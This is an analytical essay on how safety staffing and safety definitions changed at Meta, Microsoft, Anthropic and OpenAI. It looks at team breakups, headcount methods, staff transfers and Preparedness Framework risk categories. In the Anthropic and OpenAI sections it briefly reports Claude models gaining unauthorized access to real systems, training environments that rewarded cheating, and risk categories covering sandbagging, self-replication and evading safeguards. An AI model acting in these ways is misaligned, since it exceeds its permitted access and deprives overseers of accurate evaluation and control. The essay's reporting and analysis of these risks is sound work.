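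New publications, including system cards, would show that somebody was still doing at least part of the work. Papers often appear many months after the research, so those from early 2024 would mostly reflect what the team did before the breakup. A lack of papers would be weaker evidence that the work had stopped, because engineers fixing a product may have nothing to publish.

As with Google's RESIN team, the most useful evidence would show whether former members could still review a model before its release, whether anyone had to answer their objections, and how many launches they had changed or delayed. If the team never had the power to delay a launch, its members couldn't have lost it when they moved.

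The number of departures should also be compared with normal turnover. If 10% of a company's staff leave in a normal year, two or three of the 25 would leave anyway. Ten departures would be a bad sign, especially if those people said their new managers gave them no time for safety work. But some might have left for better offers, so interviews with former members would be more informative than the total.

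Each further reorganization makes this harder. In May 2025, Meta split its AI work between a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations to speed up new releases, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Former Responsible AI staff still in generative AI probably got new managers again, 18 months after the promise, and those managers may not have felt bound by it.

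### Automated product risk reviews

Review rights are better documented in another part of Meta, where privacy and integrity reviewers checked changes to its apps. Previously, a product team could not release an update until these reviewers approved it. In 2025, Meta began to automate up to 90% of the reviews, according to internal documents cited in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025).

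Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases it gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements before it launches. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

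Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human experts for novel and complex issues, and auditing the automated decisions. According to documents NPR saw, Meta was also considering automating reviews involving AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These accounts are compatible if most changes in sensitive areas are trivial, like moving a button on a teenager's settings page. But trivial changes are hard to tell apart from dangerous ones, and the questionnaire leaves much of that judgment to the people who want to launch. If Meta made 1,000 changes a month, automated 900 of the reviews, and the system wrongly passed 1% of those, nine risky changes would go out each month without prior human review. Human reviewers would presumably have missed some of the nine too.

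Krieger, the former head of Responsible Innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. In his experience, some self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. But Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought automated flags could cut duplicate work, provided that people checked the system.

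When the change took effect, reviewers lost the default right to hold up a launch. A staff count would have missed this, because they could have kept the same titles, managers and colleagues. Meta still had to conduct privacy reviews under a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It also said internally that its headquarters in Ireland would still oversee decisions about products and data in the European Union, so reviewers there may have lost less.

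### The cuts of October 2025

Meta's risk organization shrank some months later. In October 2025, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told its staff that automation meant "we don't need as many roles". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported that more than 100 people were cut, while Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, wrote that the number was unspecified.

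According to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*, the cuts affected product risk program managers and a team known as GSP, which Meta merged into the newly named Regulatory Compliance Programs. If GSP had 30 people and ten lost their jobs (both numbers are invented), someone who tracked the team by name would report a loss of 30 instead of ten.

Whether these are safety jobs depends on how broadly safety work is defined. A count limited to staff who work on AI models would leave out most privacy reviewers and show no change, while a broader count that included them would show one of the larger cuts at any frontier developer, although software had taken over part of their work.

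In the same week, Meta cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" (Fortune, 2025). The cuts affected AI infrastructure, product roles and FAIR, the company's fundamental research lab, but not TBD Lab, where many of the newest senior hires worked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Lays Off 600 Employees in AI Division*. Meta had moved its Responsible AI staff to infrastructure and generative AI products two years earlier, so some of them may have been among the 600. None of these reports separates safety jobs from the rest, so they can't be used to estimate how many safety staff Meta lost.

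### The Virtue AI hires

Meta added safety or security staff in June 2026 by hiring three founders of the startup Virtue AI (Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo) and other members of their team. Axios, which had seen an internal post, reported the hires in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Virtue AI made tools that automatically attack AI systems to find weaknesses, and guardrails that restrain systems while they run. Meta was building more capable AI agents and called keeping them safe "foundational". Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR.

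On October 2, Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI employees go. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles and said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". Gold (2026) first reported this for Semafor in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. Stone also said that Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. Gold says the employees stayed four months, though the two news reports are only 99 days apart.

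Neither report says how many people came from Virtue AI. Suppose there were 12, that they arrived on June 25 and left on October 2, and that Meta had 50 other safety staff all year. Different ways of counting would then give these results for 2026:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Headcount at the end of 2025 and of 2026 | 50 and 50 |
| Headcount at the end of June 2025 and of June 2026, if there were also 50 in 2025 | 50 and 62 |
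| Average of the four quarter-end headcounts in 2026 | 56 |
| Average over every day of 2026 | About 53 |
| Arrivals and departures in 2026 | 12 and 12 |

The year-end counts omit the 12 hires, who together did more than three person-years of paid work. A count every June would show growth of 24%, then a cut of almost a fifth a year later. Quarterly counts include the hires but exaggerate their effect, because the 99 days happen to include two quarter-ends. Only a record of arrivals and departures shows that Meta hired a whole team and then lost it.

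This error is more likely when companies hire whole teams at once. If 12 people join one at a time, some will probably still be there in December. Axios called the Virtue AI deal the latest example of hiring a team without buying the company, and noted that Meta had done the same in March with Dreamer, a startup that helps people build AI agents.

The Virtue AI staff would also appear in some counts but not others. Gold calls the company both an "AI safety startup" and an "AI security startup". A count that excluded security might never have included its staff, and a count based on safety units would depend on what Friedman and Fergus called the teams where they placed them. Meta named an AI security team to the Future of Life Institute in July 2026 but gave no headcount. If the Virtue AI staff were on that team, Meta could give the same answer the next year without revealing that they had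 left.

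## Microsoft's closed ethics team and rising responsible-AI total

Microsoft has published totals for the people who work on responsible AI, whereas Meta gave the Future of Life Institute no number for its safety staff. Microsoft's total rose in 2023, the same year the company closed its Ethics and Society team. Microsoft could therefore appear to be either cutting or expanding this work, depending on whether someone followed only the team or only the totals.

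### The Ethics and Society team

The Ethics and Society team was part of Microsoft's AI organization. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, it was largest in 2020, with about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left it with about seven. On March 6, 2023, John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The company was laying off about 10,000 people at the time.

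Most members had moved to other jobs at Microsoft after the October reorganization. Platformer doesn't give the team's size just before the reorganization, so it's unclear how many moved. If the team had already shrunk from 30 to 24, then 17 people left it that month, not 23. Platformer wrote that Microsoft had laid off the "entire" team, which is accurate for March 2023, but about seven people lost their jobs, not 30.

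Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules and principles for the whole company. A former employee told Platformer that people would read the principles and not know how they applied to their work. Ethics and Society showed them how to apply the principles, and wrote rules where there were none. If a principle requires AI products to be transparent, the designer of an email assistant might still have to decide whether to label replies the assistant drafted, and whether recipients should see the label. Product teams could take such questions to Ethics and Society, which Fortune (2023) described as a consulting body for them. The team also invented Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine how a product could cause harm.

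In 2022 the team wrote a memo on Bing Image Creator, which turns text into pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E system. A user who typed just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could get images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking living artists' names and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

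The memo is good evidence that the team found specific problems in specific products, which a list of principles can't do by itself, but weaker evidence that the team could get those problems fixed. The launch came in the same month as the reorganization, so Microsoft probably decided how to respond to the memo while the team still had most of its members.

### The published totals

Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office of Responsible AI, published staff figures on May 1, 2023, eight weeks after the closure. In Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), she wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later, Microsoft's first annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) gave a total of over 400. The governance chapters of the next two, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and *Responsible AI Transparency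 Report 2026* (2026), describe the staff but give no total.

| Date | Total | Full time | Whom Microsoft describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Nearly 350 | 129 (about 37%) | People who work on responsible AI full time or as a core part of their jobs |
| End of 2023 | Over 400 | More than half | A "responsible AI community" in research, policy, engineering, sales and other functions |
| 2025 report | Gap (none in governance chapter) | Gap | The Office of Responsible AI, leaders and "champions" across the company's divisions, and teams such as the AI Red Team and Microsoft Research |
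| 2026 report | Gap (none in governance chapter) | Gap | A "governance community" of senior executives, division-level leaders and champions |

Champions are employees whom senior leaders choose to help their colleagues follow the company's responsible-AI rules.

Crampton wrote that the number had grown since 2017 but gave no figure earlier than the one in the first row, so nobody outside Microsoft can compare the totals before and after the closure. Even a complete series might not show the closure, because seven people are only 2% of 350, and eight new hires elsewhere in the same month would have produced a net gain.

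Members of the community work in units all over the company, although news reports such as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) have treated the community as a team. The total is therefore closer to a count of roles than of people in safety units. But it is looser than a role count, because someone can have responsible AI as a core part of her job and still spend most of her week on something else. Only the 129 full-time staff would certainly belong in a count of responsible-AI roles.

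Since then, it has become harder to tell who is in the community. The 2025 definition includes Microsoft Research, an entire division, but doesn't specify how many of its researchers belong. In 2026, Microsoft also said that some employees who build custom AI systems for customers were members. These employees submitted about 30% of the cases in its Sensitive Uses program, which reviews systems that could, for example, injure someone or affect their access to healthcare. The community therefore includes some of the people whose systems the program reviews. If a future total includes all such employees, it could rise just because Microsoft sells more custom AI.

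### How a team can close while the total rises

Suppose a company has 350 people working on responsible AI, 130 of them full time, and lays off a team of seven full-time staff. The total will still reach 400 if the company adds 57 people from somewhere else. The effect on the work depends on where they come from:

| Source of the 57 people | New total | New full-time number | Change in work, in full-time workers |
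|---|---|---|---|
| New hires, all full time | 400 | 180 | +50 |
| Engineers who transfer to responsible AI full time | 400 | 180 | +50 |
| Engineers who become champions for one day a week | 400 | 123 | +4.4 |
| Lawyers who already spent one day a week on AI and whom the company now counts | 400 | 123 | −7 |

The total is the same in all four cases. The full-time number distinguishes the first two cases from the last two, but not hiring from transfers, or new part-time work from a wider definition.

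Microsoft said its responsible-AI community grew by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, which from a base of 350 gives about 408 people. More than half worked full time, so there were at least 205 full-time members, up from 129 in May. That increase of at least 76 is larger than the whole community's growth of about 58, so the number of part-time members must have fallen, from about 221 to 203 or fewer.

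Some part-time members must have gone full time or left the community, because full-time hiring alone would have left the part-time number unchanged and new part-time champions would have raised it. More than 50 new champions joined in 2023. If most of them joined after May and were part time, even more people must have stopped being part-time members.

This comparison assumes that both counts covered the same kinds of full-time work. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to find weaknesses in its AI systems by attacking them. Shortly before its 2024 report, the company widened this testing beyond traditional security risks to problems such as stereotyped content. The report lists AI red teaming among the areas where full-time staff had grown. Microsoft could have started counting a tester who looked only for security holes as responsible-AI staff when the program widened, even if her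 own work stayed the same. Microsoft doesn't say that this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

The figures also don't show how many of the new members came from outside the company. Bloomberg Law reported that they included both new hires and existing employees, but didn't say how many of each. Crampton had said in 2023 that Microsoft would hire people, assign more staff to responsible AI full time, and train others across the company. Any of these could have raised the total.

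The total may also include former Ethics and Society members. Crampton wrote that Microsoft had moved some of them into user research and design teams to give those teams specialist expertise. If 15 people moved and each now spent one day a week on ethics (both numbers are invented), they would add 15 to the total but do as much ethics work as three full-time staff.

### Full-time equivalents in 2023

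Crampton's figures can be turned into a rough effort count, which adds up the shares of working time that people spend on safety. If the total was 350, then 129 people worked full time and 221 part time. With no assumption about the part-time staff, the answer is somewhere between 129 and 350 full-time equivalents. If a "core part" of a job means at least one day a week and at most four, the range narrows:

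- At one day a week, the 221 part-time staff add about 44, for a total of 173.
- At four days a week, they add about 177, for a total of 306.

The upper figure is still 77% higher than the lower one. Microsoft could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the average time part-time members spend on responsible AI.

The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) made a similar estimate from the later total. The advocacy group assumed 300 full-time equivalents, which is about right if half of the 400 people work on responsible AI full time and the other half spend half their time on it. It compared this with an estimated 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023 and concluded that at most 4% of the company's AI workforce worked on responsibility. That percentage is also shaky because the 400 include people in policy and sales, who may not be among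 the 7,133.

The growth in effort is just as uncertain. If part-time staff spent one day a week on responsible AI in both counts, effort rose by at least 42%, from 173 full-time equivalents to 246 or more. If they spent four days a week in both counts, it rose by at least 20%. In both cases effort grew faster than the 16.6% Microsoft advertised, because so much of the growth was in full-time staff. But if the average part-time member went from four days a week to one as the community changed, effort could have fallen from 306 full-time equivalents to 246 while both published numbers rose.

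### Microsoft's explanation and the staff's objection

Microsoft gave different reasons in private and in public. In a recording of an October 2022 meeting obtained by Platformer, Montgomery told the team that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company. One member asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He also said that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of its energy would go into individual product teams.

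In her public explanation, Crampton wrote that a single team or discipline could not have met Microsoft's objectives, and that experience had shown which structures best spread responsible-AI practices across the company. She also pointed to new investment in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models.

The two explanations are compatible, because a company in a hurry might well want its ethics specialists working directly with its engineers. But Montgomery was speaking to staff, not the public, and closer to the event, so his account is better evidence of why Microsoft broke up the team when it did. Crampton doesn't mention the pressure for speed in the post.

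Microsoft's statement to Platformer in March 2023 gave little detail about who would take over the ethics team's work. In *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) took it to mean that product teams were now "stocked up" with people accountable for the company's AI principles. Microsoft's wording was vaguer, since it made those people accountable "along with all of us at Microsoft".

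One employee told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the design of AI products and exposed the business and the public to risk. The staff were well placed to know what the team had done and whether anyone had asked to take over its work, but less able to judge what product teams would do later. They spoke anonymously, and some had presumably just lost their jobs.

The published totals don't answer their objection. They count red-teamers, policy lawyers and designers alike, so a community of 350 or 400 could include nobody who did what Ethics and Society used to do. The 2024 report's description of the champions is a better answer. Microsoft had over 140 of them, and their duties included troubleshooting and advising colleagues on how to apply the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rule book. That is close to the job the former employee described, so Microsoft had assigned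 the work to someone, at least on paper, though it didn't say how much time champions had for it.

Microsoft reports that its staff handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases between July 2025 and June 2026. The Sensitive Uses program had received over 1,900 submissions since 2019, averaging about 240 a year before July 2025. The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

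Responsible-AI work continued after Microsoft closed the team, and some of it grew. But the number of reviews could have risen without more reviewers, because Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions about a product and then automatically sends them the requirements that apply. Like the count of RESIN's reviews at Google, these figures don't show how often a review led to a change in the product.

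## Anthropic's transfers of engineers to safety work in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic gave the Future of Life Institute no figure for its safety staff, but twice later that year it announced that it had moved employees into safety or security work. These employees had been building products and training models, whereas most of the people OpenAI, Google and Meta moved in their reorganizations already worked on safety. Anthropic's transfers therefore increased the amount of safety work as well as the number of people an outsider might count as safety staff.

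### The 150 product engineers

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic published a post about tests in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers had also moved from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, but the company didn't say how many. Product teams had stopped developing most new features.

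Anthropic's effort was probably mostly over by the time the company announced it. It began in early April, well before the company discovered the incidents, because its security team thought the risks were growing faster than the defenses. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its employees were using AI agents on a much larger scale. The company set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its earlier work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

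Some press accounts were unclear about when the transfers happened. Fortune (2026) reported that they started in April, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* said that Anthropic "is seconding" the engineers, as if the transfers were just starting. A researcher who relied on ITPro would count 150 additional safety staff at Anthropic in September, though most of them may have returned to product work two months earlier.

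It is also unclear how many of the 150 engineers should be counted as safety staff. Reliability work often just means keeping a service running. If 90 engineers went to security, 40 to reliability and 20 to privacy (an invented split), a count of alignment researchers wouldn't change, a count that included security would rise by 90, and one that also included privacy would rise by 110.

A count of staff by team also depends on whether the engineers changed teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that they moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams. Anthropic wrote only that it had redirected them to those subjects, and they could have done that work under their old managers.

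The company-wide effort produced changes that matter for catastrophic risk. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These measures make it harder for outsiders to steal a model and for a model to escape. But Anthropic acknowledged that the work had failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The incidents it reported in July took place in a partner's test environment, so the engineers could have done everything asked of them without preventing those incidents.

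Other employees took on safety work that spring without changing jobs. In April, Anthropic froze its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules it uses to train models, for roughly a month. Some environments rewarded cheating, so the company asked the employees responsible for the environments to test and fix them during the freeze. It flagged more than 10% of them. If 60 people (also an invented number) spent four weeks on these repairs, they did nearly five person-years of safety work. That work would appear in an effort count but not in a unit count.

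### The transfers announced in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced more transfers on November 30 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Much of the essay is about legislation. He argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, though he still opposed stopping altogether.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models). The company was moving more than 100 others to these projects, including some of its senior technical team leaders.

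The headline of Mathur's article refers to Anthropic moving "100 staff", which could suggest that the dozens were part of the 100. Mathur's text, Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* and Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, all describe the 100 as in addition to the dozens. All three paraphrase the same essay, so their agreement is good evidence of what Amodei wrote, but it does not independently confirm that the transfers took place.

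The accounts differ on timing and destination. Mathur wrote that Anthropic "is now moving" the 100, while Deutscher wrote that it "plans to reassign" them, so a count on the day of the essay might have included the dozens and few or none of the 100. Deutscher wrote that they would join Anthropic's "safety team", though the company had named at least four such teams to the Future of Life Institute, while Mathur referred to "projects". A pre-training engineer could join a security project and still report to the head of pre-training, and would then be included in a role count but not in a unit count.

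None of these accounts gives the number of staff who moved to each of the four activities. Security may have received a large share, since many of the other measures in the essay concern it. Mathur reported that Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and begun replacing outside software with its own. The company was also improving its training environments and data to make models better aligned, so alignment presumably received some of the staff. Still, "more than 100 people moved to safety" could mean that most went to security or that most went to alignment.

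### Adding the groups together

The 150 engineers, the dozens and the 100 can't simply be added together, because some people may be counted more than once. The 150 and the dozens probably overlap little, since the 150 came from product teams and the dozens mostly from research and inference. But the dozens could include the researchers who left pre-training and reinforcement learning in the spring. The press accounts give no start date for Amodei's "already moved", and both groups came from some of the same teams and went to some of the same work. The origin of the 100 is even less clear, and some of them may be product engineers returning to security.

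The length of the moves matters more than the overlap. Suppose that "dozens" means 36, that "more than 100" means exactly 100, and that the researchers who moved in the spring are left out. The number of people added to safety or security work since March 2026 would then depend on how long each group stayed:

| Assumption | People added by the end of January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Nobody from the April group went back, and all three groups are separate | 286 |
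| The April group went back, and the 100 are additional to the dozens | 136 |
| The April group went back, and the 100 include the dozens | 100 |
| The April group went back, and the November groups do too when pre-training starts | 0 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's exit criteria. The second fits the press accounts best, but the fourth remains possible because those accounts give no end date for the November moves and the spring transfers were temporary.

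An effort count, measured in person-years, would include temporary work. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did 37.5 person-years of work. The 136 people in the second row would do about 16 person-years if they stayed for six weeks, but 136 if they stayed for a year. The smaller group could do less than half as much work as the larger one, or more than three times as much.

### The missing baseline

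Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, describes the "responsible development" of AI as part of the company's legal purpose. The filing put Anthropic's workforce at about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The 136 people would be about 2.6% of the later figure.

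The number of safety staff before the transfers is much harder to find. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists figures from the nearly 440-page prospectus, including revenue per employee and the share of code that Claude writes, but none for safety staff or spending. Mint chose its numbers because they were striking, so this omission is only weak evidence that the prospectus has no such figures. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* said Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. That fraction could be 10% or 40%, and "efforts" could mean people, money or computing power.

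As with OpenAI's shift of compute to safety, readers need a baseline to judge the size of this transfer. Adding 136 people would be a 68% increase if Anthropic had 200 safety staff beforehand, but about 14% if it had 1,000.

Anthropic was also growing so fast that a transfer could raise the number of safety staff while their share of the workforce fell. If 10% of its 940 employees in 2024 worked on safety, or 94 people, it would have needed 530 by September 2026 to keep that share. Adding only the 136 would have brought the total to 230, or 4.3% of its staff. The company presumably hired safety staff as well, but the announced transfers are small next to its ordinary hiring. Between the two dates it grew by an average of about 208 people a month, or roughly the size of the November group every three weeks.

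### What the transfers cost Anthropic

New hires, however, are not good substitutes for some of the engineers who moved. Someone who has spent two years on reinforcement learning at Anthropic knows which training environments tend to reward cheating and which parts of the code are fragile. A new employee might need months to learn this. Senior technical leaders are scarcer still, and when one moves, the old team loses a manager as well as a researcher.

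ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company was using the extra time to make staffing and technical changes, and quoted Amodei on "costly delays" to its model launches.

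Anthropic did this soon after listing its shares, when new investors had reason to want rapid growth. A month earlier, Zvi had concluded from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The November delay is evidence against the first conclusion, at least for six weeks. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic accepted a large financial cost, since its shares rose almost 16% on the day of the essay. OpenAI announced a similar delay a few hours later, which reduced the risk that Anthropic would fall behind.

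The delay makes the transfers more believable, but it also means Anthropic gives up less by lending pre-training engineers to a security project for six weeks, because they have less urgent work when no large training run is about to start. If they return in January, Anthropic will have used a gap in its schedule sensibly, without permanently enlarging its safety staff. If the senior leaders are still working on alignment or security in mid-2027, after pre-training has restarted, the case for a lasting change will be much stronger.

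Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint. If AI can replace much of the coding that the transferred engineers used to do, their old teams' output may fall by less than their headcount. The same tools could also let those engineers fix far more security problems than a group of the same size could have in 2024. But the volume of code is a poor measure of either kind of work, and Claude can't easily replace a senior researcher's judgment about which experiment to run.

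Anthropic may also need more safety staff just to keep up with its model development. METR, the outside evaluator, estimated from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported. Anthropic said that it was already producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them that spring, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. If the number of environments doubles and the number of reviewers rises by half, each reviewer has a third more to check.

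All the transfer figures come from Anthropic, which competes for staff and customers partly on its reputation for safety. It has good reasons not to invent them, since hundreds of employees could contradict a false number and, by November, shareholders could have sued over one. But these risks do little to discourage vague figures, and "dozens" and "more than 100" would be true of many different outcomes.

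Embedded evaluators, like the Apollo staff working inside OpenAI, could check more. Anthropic has begun working with some, but Zvi argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies were giving embedded evaluators less access than promised. Checking a staff transfer should need less access than examining a model. An evaluator could ask in December for the transferred employees' start dates, managers and current projects, and ask again in June.

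## How written definitions of safety have changed

A company can also change its definition of safety without reassigning anyone, by rewriting a policy or mission statement. Some rewrites widen the scope of safety to cover more risks or activities, some narrow it, and some change the term but keep the same scope. New wording affects resources only if somebody's work changes too, though critics and companies both tend to treat it as a sign of how much safety matters to a company.

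### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI's nonprofit describes its mission every year on a US tax form. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the forms for 2016 to 2024. Despite the headline, her list has six versions and so only five changes:

| Tax years | What was new |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly |
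| 2018 and 2019 | No mention of sharing plans |
| 2020 | Minor edits |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI, and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | The AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | OpenAI will "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The 2024 version, in OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), uses neither "safe" nor "safely". It also leaves out the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there from the start. Gioino writes that "safely" was in every earlier form, but her list has it only for 2022 and 2023. The forms before those used "safe".

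Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change and linked it to OpenAI becoming a business focused on profit. He wrote that it would be hard to hold boards accountable for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentioned it. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

OpenAI was already using the short version of its mission before Sam Altman signed the form in November 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, opens with almost the same sentence, then commits the company to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". OpenAI therefore still used the word "safely", but outside the mission. This only partly answers Ebrahim, because a company can rewrite its policy documents more easily than the purpose its board is supposed to pursue.

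The removal narrowed OpenAI's stated purpose, but it is poor evidence that the work changed, since someone who tested models for biological risks had the same job before and after Altman signed.

### Risk categories in the Preparedness Framework

When OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division in 2023, it also widened its written definition of safety. In an update for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI wrote that Preparedness, its dedicated team for catastrophic risks, would complement and extend the work of Safety Systems and other existing efforts. That December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) assigned Preparedness to evaluate, monitor and forecast those risks, and to ask Safety Systems, Superalignment, Security and Policy Research to recommend safeguards. The company called the framework part of a larger approach that also covered bias, hallucination and misuse.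 Preparedness was a new team, unlike much of Superalignment.

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. The 2025 version sets stricter criteria for tracking a risk, which means testing for it before each major release. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A separate list of research categories covers risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track.

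In May 2026 the company added a separate document for regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, with categories of its own. The main risks moved around like this:

| Risk | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | 2026 document for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Included |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Included |
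| AI self-improvement | Tracked, under model autonomy | Tracked separately | Under loss of control |
| Models that copy and sustain themselves | Tracked, under model autonomy | Research | Under loss of control |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Absent | Included as harmful manipulation |
| Sandbagging (doing worse on tests than in real use) | Not named | Research | Under loss of control |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 revision, promised a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most". Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and attention to models that evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns.

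Nuclear weapons are one area where the scope of safety has narrowed. OpenAI argued that outsiders can't fully study the subject without classified information, and that anyone building a bomb still needs fissile material. It also expected nuclear risks to be of "substantially greater severity" and promised to prioritize research on them. It therefore seems more likely that OpenAI demoted these risks because they are hard to measure than because it believed the danger was small.

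Persuasion is harder to classify. OpenAI wrote that many of the risks from persuasion need solutions from society as a whole and don't fit the new definition of severe harm. But in 2023 the company had described the highest level of persuasive ability as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and a model with that ability could presumably do severe harm. OpenAI may have come to think such a model is unlikely or too hard to test for, but it didn't give either as its reason.

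Some of the persuasion work also moved to other categories. In 2023, OpenAI counted tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as persuasion. In 2025, it put deception under a research category called Undermining Safeguards and social engineering under Long-range Autonomy. It left the rest to the Model Spec, its bans on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The framework became narrower, but OpenAI's safety work as a whole may not have.

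When OpenAI split up the model autonomy category, it mostly reworded the same risks, though it gave some of them lower priority. Adding sandbagging widened the range of risks covered, unless OpenAI had already been checking for it as part of deception.

OpenAI also widened its definition of "critical", its highest level of cyber capability. In 2023 a model had to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025 it only had to do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model could reach the critical level sooner. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its next model, Astra, might have reached that level. It applied its strictest security rules to Astra and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they complied. Astra might have triggered the same response under the 2023 wording, because both versions also include models that can plan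 and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

### A second definition for regulators

OpenAI (2026) described the Frontier Governance Framework as a response to legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remained the basis of OpenAI's own approach, so the company has two written definitions of severe harm in force. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that definition but not the one in the Preparedness Framework.

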